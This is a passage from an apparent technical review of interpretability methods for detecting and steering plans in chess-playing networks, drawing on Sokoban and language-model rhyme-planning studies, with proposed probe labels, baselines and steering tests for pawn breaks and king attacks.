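*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that the plan is visible without any probe. Each layer of the network has a list of 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one position in that list, taken across the whole board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 that hold parts of a path. A high number for a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Some of these channels are short-term and cover only the next ten steps or so, while others are long-term and cover later steps. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the later push until the first box has passed, and a short-term channel then takes over.

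The network builds these paths with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies around every square. The first kernels mark a few squares next to boxes, targets and the player. Extension kernels then copy a high number to the next square along the path, forwards from a box or backwards from a target, and other kernels let the path turn a corner. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which the extension kernels also pass back along the path. This deletes the path's last few squares and allows another route to form. If two routes for the same box remain, each weakens the other until only the stronger one is active. When the researchers cut the connections through which the routes weaken each other, both stayed active.

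In 2024 the team found no sign that the network compares the values of several complete plans, though they had low confidence in this conclusion. According to the later account, a network can evaluate plans without such a comparison because bad routes lose strength at the point where they fail.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested how much the network depends on these channels in two experiments. In the first, they erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, but let the network recompute them from the present board. The share of solved levels fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to a random 37 of the path channels. In the second, they edited the channels to change the next action. Edits to the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the probe, and edits to the player's channels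 succeeded in 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A chess probe could have the same flaw, and steering with its weights would then underestimate how strongly the network depends on its plan.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) gave teams of AI agents the same trained network and the research question of Bush and colleagues, but withheld the findings and blocked web access. The agents recovered 75.8% of the findings on average. They did better at probing than at explaining how plans form or at planting new ones, and they missed that paths grow from both ends. The study adds no new mechanism, and it is a weak replication because the agents' language models were released about a year after the original paper and may have been trained on its results. Its most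 useful observation for chess concerns the other AI research systems in the comparison, which recovered between 6% and 19% of the findings. Du and Chung attribute this partly to unsuitable probe labels, chosen early, that limited all the later work based on them.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so we can ask whether it plans a rhyming couplet, just as we can ask whether a chess network plans its game. The model could write the second line freely and look for a rhyme at the end, or choose the rhyme first and write towards it, and readers can't tell which it did from the finished couplet.

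In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it answered with a line about hunger that ends in "rabbit". As Lin and colleagues did with Leela, they replaced parts of the model with sums of learned features and traced which features led to the last word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

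The researchers then suppressed these features and added one for "green", trying the edit at one token after another. It affected the last word only when they made it at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" there also changed the middle of the line. In the original line, features for "rabbit" had helped to produce the word "like", which leads up to a comparison with a starving rabbit. Without those features, the model wrote a different transition that suits "habit". The model had therefore used the planned final word to choose the words before it.

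In a random sample of 25 other poems, the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. Some of these lines lead naturally to the new ending. One poem about moonlight originally ended with a peaceful night, and after the edit the moon lit up the path of a white rabbit. But the successes also include a poem about a chatbot "who tried to be helpful and green", where the edit forced the ending and the rest of the line did little to make it fit.

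Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may sometimes write without a plan. They present their results as proof that such planning exists in this model and do not estimate how common it is.

### Planning or improvising

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) turned the rhyme experiment into a formal test with two conditions. Suppose the model is about to write the token $y_n$ and will later write $y_m$. A feature meets one of the conditions, future-token encoding, if it promotes $y_m$. To check this, the researchers convert the feature's direction into a score for every token in the vocabulary and see whether $y_m$ is among the highest.

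Precursor influence requires an intervention. The researchers subtract a multiple of the feature's direction from the activations at an early token and let the model write again. The feature passes if three things happen:

- the next token, $y_n$, changes
- at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$ changes
- $y_m$ no longer appears in the output

A feature that meets both conditions counts as planning. If it promotes $y_m$ but influences the text only when the model writes $y_m$, the model is improvising.

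Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters, gave a clearly different result from Claude on this test. It completed the carrot couplet with a line that ends in "a crunchy habit", but none of its features met both conditions. Features for the sound of the rhyme and for the idea of compulsion were present, while those for "habit" had an effect only at the last word. So one model can produce a good rhyme by planning and another by improvising. Two chess networks that both play a flawless minority attack could differ in the same way.

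Nainani and colleagues also examined 60 short programming tasks that the model had solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36. In one of the planning cases, the model had to write code that sorts pairs by their second element, which requires the index 1 near the end of the line. Features for "1" were active several tokens earlier, and suppressing them made the model close the bracket too soon and fail the task. Some cases were unclear because the edit turned the output into nonsense, and others because the prompt already contained the target token, which the model might have been copying.

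An edit can pass the test for precursor influence just by derailing the model, because that also changes the next token and later ones and removes the target. The researchers exclude obvious nonsense, but a sensible continuation on another subject would still pass. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the target with a new one, "green", and the model produced it, which is much harder to achieve by accident.

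The requirement that the very next token must change is too strict for chess, where two plans can share the next move.

### Does the line prepare for its ending?

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) argues that being able to read a future word from a model's activations is not by itself evidence of planning. For example, if a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could easily predict numbers far ahead, but the model doesn't need to plan for any of them. Similarly, when a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin", a representation of Austin may be active as soon as the model has read "Texas", and removing it may prevent the model from writing "Austin". But the model would have written "is" anyway, so the coming answer didn't influence that word.

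They therefore require two kinds of planning. In forward planning, a representation of the future word causes the model to write it. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write a context in which the word fits.

The simplest case is the choice between "a" and "an". A sentence about someone who handles financial records needs "an", but only because "accountant" comes next. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", the middle ones improved with size, and the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Features for the coming noun were active before the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five in sentences that a model had got wrong made "an" much more likely. Neither edit had much effect on sentences that need "a". The models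 write "a" by default, so the coming noun matters mostly when "an" is needed. In chess, a plan would likewise be easiest to detect in moves that the network would rarely play without it.

In couplets, the researchers suppressed the features for the expected rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. The largest model then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes without any edit. This shows forward planning, and because the words in the middle of the line also changed, the experiment appears to show backward planning as well.

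A further test, however, suggests that the edit changed the middle of the line without making it lead better into the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original line and from the line written under the edit, then had the model finish both while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the edit had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more easily from the edited line, but it did equally well with both.

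Backward planning may be starting to appear in the larger models. Steering them with features for a specific word sometimes led them to write a whole phrase around it, such as "in the night", and this happened more often as model size increased. But even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely planned several words ahead. These results come from one family of models, all much smaller than the leading ones.

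### Three conditions for calling something a plan

Together, these studies suggest three conditions that a representation should meet before anyone calls it a plan:

1. The aim can be read early. A probe finds it in the activations before the network takes the steps that lead to it, and does so better than a probe that sees only the board.
2. Changing the aim changes the outcome. After an edit that replaces one aim with another, the network brings about the new one, and does so more often than after a random edit of the same size.
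3. Changing the aim also changes the steps in between, and the new steps suit the new aim.

Each condition rules out a different mistake. If the supposed aim can't be read from the network early, the network may be improvising, as Gemma does with its rhyme. If editing the aim leaves the outcome unchanged, the probe may have found a forecast that the network doesn't use. If the edit changes the outcome but not the preparation for it, the network may only be biased toward one particular move, like the model that ended its line with "green". The look-ahead results for Leela meet the first condition for short forced lines, but they don't test the other two for an aim that the network pursues over many moves.

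Nobody has tested all three conditions on a plan in chess. Such a test could start from a Carlsbad position in which the minority attack and the central break are about equally good. Before White has committed to either, a probe should be able to predict which one the network will follow. Replacing the aim of b5 with that of e4 should then make the network play e4 later. It should also prepare that move with a knight on e2 and a pawn on f3, instead of putting a rook on b1 and a pawn on a4.

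Hanna and Ameisen's test can help judge whether those moves really prepare for the e4 break. The researcher would let the network play five white moves with the edit and five without it, push the pawn to e4 in both resulting positions, and have a strong engine evaluate the results. If e4 works much better after the moves made with the edit, those moves prepared for it. If it works equally well in both positions, the edit changed White's moves without making them prepare for e4.

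### What does not carry over to chess

The Sokoban player has no opponent, so a planned push happens unless the network changes its plan. This is one reason a probe can predict the push 50 steps ahead. No opponent can block the language model's plan for a couplet either, because the model writes every word of the line. In chess, Black can stop b5 however hard White tries to achieve it, so the second condition needs a measure of how hard White tries as well as how often White succeeds.

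Sokoban is deterministic, meaning each action has exactly one result, so the network can choose a box's route before the first push. In chess, White can't choose a piece's route in advance, because the position at White's next turn depends on Black's reply.

Sokoban also has a fixed goal, which is to get every box onto a target. The network chooses which box goes to which target and by what route, and it can store the whole plan as one arrow per square. Similar labels may work for a chess pawn that goes from b2 to b4 and then b5, but they could entirely miss an attack on the king.

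The last difference is memory. The DRC carries its path channels from one step to the next, and it solves far fewer levels without their stored contents. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied is memoryless, so its activations don't carry over from one move to the next. A lack of memory doesn't rule out long plans. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, which is memoryless, on Sokoban. A probe on its activations reached an F1 score of 84.5% and predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. The ResNet was the weaker player, solving 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels against 76.6% for the DRC. It worked out the whole route again at every step, and its plan did not improve over the course of a level.

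Memory also affects how long an edit lasts. Lindsey and colleagues could change a whole line of verse with one edit at the line break, because the model uses its activations at earlier tokens to generate each new token. In a chess network without memory, an edit lasts for only one move, so the experimenter has to repeat it each time White is to move. If White then heads for e4, the repeated edits may be pushing the network in that direction even if it has no aim that lasts from one move to the next.

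## A plan as an intended target: labels and probes for pawn breaks and king attacks

Under the target definition, the plan in the minority attack is a board with a white pawn on b5. To train a probe for this plan, a researcher labels each training position by whether White is heading for b5, based on the rest of the game, rollouts or human judgement. The trained probe then scores b5 in new positions, and this score is the plan readout.

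### Hindsight, rollouts and human judgement

The easiest way to label a position is to check whether White played b5 later in the game, within a set number of plies such as 20. Karpov took 14 plies to get from b4 to b5, so a window of six would miss his attack. A window of 60 would include pushes unrelated to what White was doing at the start. The games should be ones the network played, because a label from a human game shows what a person did next, and the network might have played differently.

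A hindsight label records only whether b5 occurred in one game, so it is a yes or a no even if the network would play b5 in 70% of the possible continuations. The researcher can estimate that percentage with rollouts, by having the network play both sides from the same position many times and counting how often b5 occurs. The network has to sample its moves from the policy's probabilities, because always playing the most probable move would produce the same game every time.

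Labelling one position with 200 rollouts of 20 plies each can take 4,000 runs of the network. A hindsight label is equivalent to a single rollout if the network played the game the same way it plays the rollouts, so the noise in these labels averages out over many positions. A researcher could train the probe on hindsight labels from a million positions and use the full set of rollouts only for the test set, where each label has to be accurate. All positions from one game should go into the same set, because neighbouring positions are nearly identical.

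Neither method can label a plan that Black always prevents. A strong human player might recognise the plan from White's preparation, but people tend to name the plan they would choose themselves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) showed grandmasters positions from AlphaZero's games and asked for a move. In one position, the grandmaster suggested a pawn push on the kingside. AlphaZero moved its queen instead, partly to prepare a pawn break on b4, in front of White's own king. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called this break "not natural". The same player would probably have missed the plan if asked to label the position before seeing the analysis.

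Recent chess datasets offer little help in labeling plans, even when the papers that use them are about strategy. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) trains language models on Lichess puzzles that each lead to a tactical win. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) also uses Lichess puzzles, with themes that a program assigns and players' votes refine, and adds 30 puzzles from a children's book on tactics. *CHSM8* (2026) presents a network that plays in a style the user describes in words. Its dataset has five style descriptions for each of 30.1 million game sides (one player's half of a game). These descriptions aren't limited to tactics, but each covers a whole game, so they don't show whether White was planning b5 on move 18.

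### A worked label for b5

Suppose White has a pawn on b4 in the Carlsbad structure, and b5 occurs within 20 plies in 142 of 200 rollouts. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The label and its standard error are

$$\hat p = \frac{142}{200} = 0.71, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{200}} \approx 0.03.$$

The standard error estimates how much the label would vary if the researcher repeated the 200 rollouts. The true rate is probably within two standard errors of the label, between about 0.65 and 0.77.

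We can interpret this rate by comparing it with how often b5 occurs in other positions with the same pawns. If that base rate is 0.45, the rate in this position is 0.26 higher, or about eight standard errors, so something other than the pawns makes the network favour b5 here. In another position, b5 might occur in 96 rollouts, a rate of 0.48, which is within one standard error of the base rate and can be explained by the pawn structure alone. With only 10 rollouts per position, the standard error would be about 0.14, and even the difference of 0.26 could easily be chance.

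The researcher can also train the probe to predict the difference from the base rate. In log odds, the probability of 0.71 is 0.90 and the base rate of 0.45 is −0.20, so the label would be 1.10. Recognising the structure alone would then not help the probe predict the label.

### A label for a king attack

No single move defines an attack on the king. White may sacrifice on h7, open the f-file or advance the g-pawn. The attack may succeed without checkmate if Black has to give up a piece to stop it.

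One possible label for king attacks is based on the number of attackers near the king. The king zone is the black king's square and all squares next to it. At each of White's turns in a rollout, a program counts the white pieces and pawns that attack at least one square in this zone. The rollout contains a king attack if, within 20 plies, the count rises by at least two, reaches at least three, and is still that high on White's next turn. The last requirement excludes pieces that only pass by during an exchange. The label is the share of rollouts that contain an attack, which the researcher can again compare with the base rate for the structure.

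These thresholds are arbitrary, and hand-written rules about the king can differ a lot from a network's evaluation. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) compared Stockfish's neural network with its older hand-written evaluation. The hand-written rule for king safety covers weak squares, the pawns sheltering the king and the opponent's attacking chances. On a measure of how much each concept contributes to the evaluation, king safety scored 0.086 in the hand-written version but only 0.019 in the network. The network had apparently learned a different way to assess king safety, since it still evaluated attacks well, and often better than the rule, which tended to overrate an immediate attack by a rook or queen.

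A rule that counts attackers could go wrong in the same way. The researcher should therefore repeat the experiment with other thresholds and have strong players check a few hundred rollouts without seeing the labels. Recognising an attack in a finished continuation is much easier than guessing the network's plan in advance.

### Same pawns, different plans

The pawn structure alone predicts many breaks, so a probe can score well without detecting a plan. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a test set has 10,000 positions, 1,000 of them with the Carlsbad pawn structure. b5 follows in 45% of those 1,000 and in 3% of the other 9,000.

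A common measure for such a test is the AUROC, the probability that a random position in which b5 followed scores higher than a random one in which it didn't, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. A probe that detects only the Carlsbad structure reaches 0.78, even though it gives every Carlsbad position the same score.

Comparing positions with identical pawns removes this advantage. The researcher groups positions by the exact placement of both sides' pawns, then forms pairs within each group in which the network follows different plans. For example, rollouts from position A might lead to b5 in 71% of cases and e4 in 9%, while rollouts from position B lead to b5 in 16% and e4 in 59%. The probe gets this pair right if it gives b5 a higher score in A than in B. A probe that reads only the pawns gives both positions the same score, so it can't do better than the 50% expected by chance.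 With 400 pairs from different games, the standard error at chance is 2.5 percentage points, so a result of 58% would be good evidence that the probe reads more than the pawns.

In many of the pairs, the network's next move, such as castling, should be the same in both positions. Otherwise the probe could succeed just by reading the next move. It could also succeed just by detecting where the pieces are. If A has a rook on b1 and B doesn't, a probe that detects only this rook gets the pair right, even though such a rook doesn't always mean a minority attack (it didn't in Botvinnik's game against Keres).

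### What the probe has to beat

To measure how well the placement of the pieces predicts the labels, the researcher can train a model on the raw board with the same labels. A linear model only adds up a weight for each piece on each square, so it can't represent combinations such as a rook behind a pawn that is free to advance. A small neural network can, which makes it a stronger baseline. A third model, trained only on the pawns, shows how much of the result on ordinary, unmatched positions comes from the pawn structure.

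Another baseline, a probe on a randomly initialised network as in the look-ahead study by Jenner and colleagues, may be less informative than it seems. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) trained versions of Stockfish's network on data that lacked one concept, such as the advantage of having both bishops, and measured how much weaker each version played. Across six concepts, the accuracy of a neural-network probe correlated at 0.73 with this loss of strength. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network left the correlation almost unchanged at 0.72, whereas subtracting the accuracy on the network that had never seen the concept raised it to 0.92. Using this second baseline for a pawn break would require retraining the network on data without the break, which takes a lot of compute.

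In the same experiment, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to the concept's importance. Probes detected a pair of bishops and a pair of knights almost equally well, but removing the bishop-pair concept lowered the network's rating by 21.7 Elo points, and removing the knight-pair concept lowered it by only 10.0.

A powerful probe may also learn the task by itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, while probing a language model for parts of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. The probe can learn this control task only by memorising the label for each word. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

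Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, which tests how well a probe can memorise, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Selectivity thus separates two probes with nearly equal accuracy on the real task, and it can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the language model's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

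In chess, control tasks can use the pawn structure in place of the word. One task gives every structure a random label, so the probe has to recognise the structure and memorise its label. Another shuffles the real labels among positions with the same structure. This preserves how often b5 occurs in each structure but breaks any link between the label and the pieces. A probe that has learned only these frequencies does as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

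*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both kinds of control for language models. Its probes predict whether copying activations from a point in the model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer, which happens more often for early points than for late ones. The researchers shuffled labels among activations from the same point. The real probes outperformed the shuffled-label controls in all 50 tests, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another, so they had learned more than how far along the reasoning was.

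Control tasks are still a standard check, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels can create a trivial task that is unlike real language and is best solved by pure memorisation. The same objection applies to random labels for pawn structures, so the shuffled labels are the more useful control here.

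### What a probe can show in a memoryless network

The activations of a memoryless network can't contain any information about a plan that the board lacks. To see why, let $X$ be the board (including the side to move and castling rights), $A$ the activations and $Y$ the label. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. We can split the information in $X$ and $A$ together in two ways:

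$$I(X,A;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(A;Y\mid X) = I(A;Y) + I(X;Y\mid A).$$

Anyone who knows the board can calculate the activations, so they add nothing to it, and $I(A;Y\mid X)=0$. The last term, $I(X;Y\mid A)$, can't be negative. It follows that

$$I(A;Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

The data processing inequality implies that a sufficiently powerful predictor given only the board can match any probe on the activations. If the network also takes earlier positions as input, $X$ and the baselines' inputs must include them.

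A probe can still show that the network has made information easier to use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages that contain an opponent's plans. The encrypted text has as much mutual information with the plans as the decrypted text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but an ordinary reader can use only the decrypted text.

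Xu and colleagues measure this difference by limiting which predictors are allowed. Let $V$ be a family of predictors, such as all linear probes, and let $f[X](Y)$ be the probability that a predictor $f$ gives to the correct label after seeing $X$. The remaining uncertainty is the average loss of the best predictor in the family:

$$H_V(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in V}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\bigr].$$

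The usable information is the reduction in loss compared with a predictor that sees nothing and can only give the base rate:

$$I_V(X\to Y) = H_V(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_V(Y\mid X).$$

If $V$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller $V$, the activations can contain more usable information than the board does.

The next table gives invented results for a set of positions with various pawn structures, in which b5 follows 30% of the time.

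| Input to the linear probe | Average loss (bits) | Usable information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 | 0 |
| Pawns | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Whole board | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Activations | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Whole board and activations | 0.54 | 0.34 |

Subtracting the board's result from that of the activations gives 0.04 bits, but this understates what the network has added. The activations may no longer contain some facts about the board in a form that a linear probe can read, and the subtraction penalises them for that. *Conditional probing* (2021) solves this by giving both probes the baseline input:

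$$I_V(A\to Y\mid X) = H_V(Y\mid X) - H_V(Y\mid X,A).$$

In the example, the activations add 0.66 − 0.54 = 0.12 bits for a linear probe that already has the board as input, although they would add nothing for an unlimited predictor. To measure what the activations add beyond the pawn structure, the researcher replaces the board with the pawns in both terms.

The result depends on the family of probes, and a low value doesn't prove that the network lacks the information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can contain a lot of information in a nonlinear form that simple probes can't use. Pálsson and Björnsson observed this in a network that compressed a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuilt it. During training, a linear probe on those numbers got worse at telling whether White had a queen. The rebuilt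 board still showed this, so the 32 numbers must have contained the information. A neural-network probe measured it more accurately. For plans, it makes sense to report results for both linear and neural-network probes, each with its selectivity.

### Concepts that researchers have probed

Well before the look-ahead studies, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes for more than a hundred human concepts at every layer of AlphaZero's network and at many stages of its training. They took some concepts from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8 and programmed 116 others. For comparison, they trained probes on the raw input and on random targets. From the tenth layer of the trained network onwards, the probes explained over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score.

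All of these concepts depend only on the current position. They include whether a player has two bishops, how freely the pieces can move, and whether the opponent threatens checkmate. None of them describes what White will do over the next ten moves, so the results don't show whether AlphaZero represents plans.

The concepts that McGrath and colleagues' probes failed to detect were disproportionately about pawns. They suspect that their method was partly responsible, because it forced each probe to rely on few activations and there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces. A probe for a pawn break should therefore be allowed to use more activations. Probe accuracy for some concepts, such as threats, peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. Accuracy for a plan could follow the same pattern, so a test of the last layer alone could miss it.

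### The Strategic Test Suite

Schut and colleagues came closer to strategy by using 14 of the 15 themes in the Strategic Test Suite (STS), which has 100 positions per theme. The themes they used include undermining a pawn, controlling open files, placing knights on outposts, and advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn.

In one study, researchers ran AlphaZero's search on each position and recorded two lines: the one it preferred and one with a value at least 0.2 lower. They then looked for a direction in the activations that gives each position in the preferred line a higher score than the position at the same depth in the other line. On test data, the scores were in the right order 92% of the time at layer 19, the last layer before the policy and value heads separate. Accuracy was 76% for concepts from Stockfish's evaluation and 99% for the presence of particular pieces. In each case, a random direction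 would get the order right half the time.

The 92% doesn't show that AlphaZero represents strategic themes better than it represents Stockfish's concepts. The standard errors are 9 and 3 percentage points, so the 16-point gap is less than two standard errors. The tests also differ, because the probe for Stockfish's concepts has to distinguish positions that score high on a concept from positions that don't, while the STS probe has to distinguish a good line from a bad one.

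A direction that merely represents "this side is doing well" could pass the STS test for every theme, since the preferred line always has the higher value. To check for this, a researcher could apply the direction for open files to the positions about knight outposts. If it does equally well there, it probably has little to do with open files. The researcher could also compare lines of equal value where only one follows the theme.

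The themes also leave out most of what makes a plan. Each describes the kind of move that solves a position, whereas a plan is a choice between aims that may take many moves to reach. The theme for a-, b- and c-pawns covers b5 in the minority attack but also any other useful advance on that side, and no theme is specifically about attacking the king. The lines that Schut and colleagues used were at most five plies deep, about a third of the distance between Karpov's two pawn pushes. (They also extracted new concepts from search lines, which bear more on the sequence definition.)

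### Prediction and intention

Even a probe that beats every baseline may be detecting a prediction rather than a plan. McGrath and colleagues could tell from AlphaZero's activations whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which AlphaZero was not aiming for. When a network plays Black, its activations may predict White's push to b5 even if Black is trying to prevent it.

One way to investigate this is to take a position in which the network usually goes on to play b5 and change a detail so that the push is still legal but no longer achieves anything. One candidate is moving a black knight to d7, where it helps against the minority attack. A strong engine can check whether the change works. In the original position, it should rate preparing and playing b5 clearly above spending the same number of moves elsewhere. In the altered position, it should rate b5 no higher than the alternatives.

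Suppose, for illustration, that b5 occurs in 71% of rollouts from the original position. If it still occurs in 68% of rollouts from the altered position, where the break gains nothing, it looks more like a habit than an aim. If the rate falls to 20% but the plan readout stays high, the probe is probably detecting superficial features, such as the pawn on b4. If both fall, the readout tracks the benefit of the break, as we would expect if it represents an aim.

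An accurate forecast of b5 would fall too, so the researcher also needs positions in which forecast and aim differ. In some, b5 should have no strategic benefit, but White has to play it because Black has attacked the b4 pawn and there is no better way to save it. In others, b5 would be strong and White keeps preparing it, but Black controls the square well enough to prevent it. A forecast of b5 would be high when the push is forced and low when Black prevents it. A readout of White's aim should show the opposite pattern.

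A probe trained on whether b5 occurs will probably behave like a forecast, because it is trained to predict that outcome. To make the labels better reflect White's aim, the researcher could run the rollouts without Black moves that prevent or force b5. The share of rollouts with b5 would then depend more on what White is trying to do.

Changing the board rarely alters only one feature of the position. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its king, where moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check. A knight that moves to d7 also leaves its old square undefended and may block a bishop. The researcher should therefore remove the benefit of b5 in several ways and check that the readout falls each time. Even then, the test only shows what the readout responds to, not whether the network uses the information to choose its moves.

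## Changing the target inside the network: steering and patching tests

To test whether a network uses the target that a probe reads, a researcher has to change that target inside the network and see whether both the outcome and the preparation for it change.

### Amplifying a strategic theme in AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues ran the closest existing test. For each theme of the Strategic Test Suite, such as open files or knight outposts, they had found a vector that separates good lines from worse ones. They then pushed AlphaZero's activations towards this vector and checked whether the network solved more of the theme's positions. If $z$ stands for the activations of one layer and $v$ for the theme's vector, the new activations are

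$$\tilde z = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\,v.$$

The fraction scales $v$ to the length of $z$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength. The best value of $\beta$ in validation was only 0.01, so the formula mostly shrinks the activations. If $z$ has length 100 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the first term shortens it to 90 and the second adds a vector of length 0.1. This small addition may still matter, because $v$ is sparse and the change is concentrated on a few activations.

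Each test position $x_i$ comes with a set $S_i$ of moves that count as solutions. The score is the number of positions in which the policy's top move belongs to this set:

$$A = \sum_i \mathbb{1}\bigl[\operatorname{argmax}\,\pi(z_i)\in S_i\bigr].$$

Schut and colleagues reported the relative change, $(\tilde A - A)/A$. For example, a rise from 60 solved positions to 63 would be a 5% improvement.

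Amplification could improve the score, and it helped most with the vectors that had best separated good lines from worse ones on test data. The shrinkage is the same for every vector, so it can't explain why some vectors helped more than others. Too strong a push lowered the score. In the policy head, the validation score fell from 59.4 at $\beta = 0.01$ to 40.3 at $\beta = 2$.

The result suggests that AlphaZero uses these vectors when it chooses a move, but it provides little evidence about plans because the score covers only one move. If b4 is in the solution set and the amplified network plays it, that counts as a success even if White would never follow up with b5. If the network instead plays a rook to b1 to prepare the same attack, that counts as a failure unless the rook move is also in the set.

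### Feature steering in chess transformers

More recent experiments steer individual learned features. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (*Playing Dumb*, 2026) studied Maia-2, a transformer that predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make. They collected over a million positions in which the network blunders at its lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones. Probes could read 172 facts about the board, such as forks, pins and threatened pieces, with about 96% accuracy at every setting, so the network still represents these facts at low settings but often fails to act on them.

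The researchers decomposed part of Maia-2's activations into 16,384 features. For each fact, they picked the features that best indicated it and multiplied those features' activations by 2 to 20. At ratings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, while amplifying randomly chosen features raised it only to 16.3%. Probe accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The same information can therefore have very different effects on play with little change in probe accuracy.

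Jiao and colleagues also retrained only the output layer, separately for each fact, which raised the share of best moves to 82.8%. The activations therefore contained enough information for far more good moves than steering produced, so a weak steering effect is poor evidence that the information is missing.

All 172 facts describe the current board, and Jiao and colleagues leave planning over several moves to future work. Their method also has a limitation that matters for plans. It multiplies a feature's existing activation, so a feature at zero stays at zero. Lin and colleagues steered the Leela network BT4 in a similar way, with

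$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,a\,w,$$

where $a$ is the feature's activation and $w$ its direction. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 removes the feature. This works well for finding out which features support a move, but it cannot introduce a central break that the network isn't already representing. That requires adding a direction at a strength that doesn't depend on $a$.

Sandmann and colleagues added directions in this way when they steered Leela away from safe play to recover overridden solutions. Their controls are worth copying. They chose the steering strength on a random half of the puzzles, tested it on the other half, and repeated this over 200 random splits. They also ran the same procedure with 50 random directions. With the best setting, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed. It also failed some it had previously solved, but the overall share of solved puzzles still rose from 88.6%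 to 92.4%.

These experiments score single moves or forced lines. For an effect over a whole game, we have to look at simulated football. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) took a team that rarely passed the ball and steered it throughout complete matches. Its completed passes rose from an average of 6.0 per match to 29.8, though with large differences between matches. With a random direction that changed the team's action probabilities about as much, the average was 5.6. Steering vectors fitted in matches against one opponent also increased passing against others. Steering can therefore change behaviour over a long game with an opponent, but a team can pass at almost any time, whereas a pawn break needs preparation.

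### Which direction to add

Poupart and colleagues also explain why the usual steering direction can fail in a memoryless network. That direction is the difference between the average activations in b5 games and in e4 games. Suppose White reaches the same position in two rollouts and chooses b5 in one and e4 in the other. The activations at that position are identical, so they cancel out. Any difference must come from other positions, many of them later ones in which a rook is already on b1 or a pawn on f3. The direction then reflects the consequences of the choice and may have no influence on the choice.

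They demonstrated this with a small network that walks across a grid by one of two routes. Without steering it took the upper route 43% of the time, and with the difference of averages 41%. Their own method raised this to 82%. It computes

$$v = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(G_t - b_t)\,\nabla_h \log \pi(a_t\mid o_t)\bigr],$$

where $a_t$ is the action taken in situation $o_t$, $G_t$ is the reward that followed and $b_t$ is a baseline for the reward. The gradient is the change in the activations $h$ that would make the action more likely. The method averages these changes, giving positive weight to actions that led to more reward than the baseline and negative weight to the others. In chess, the reward could be 1 for a rollout in which White plays e4 and 0 for any other.

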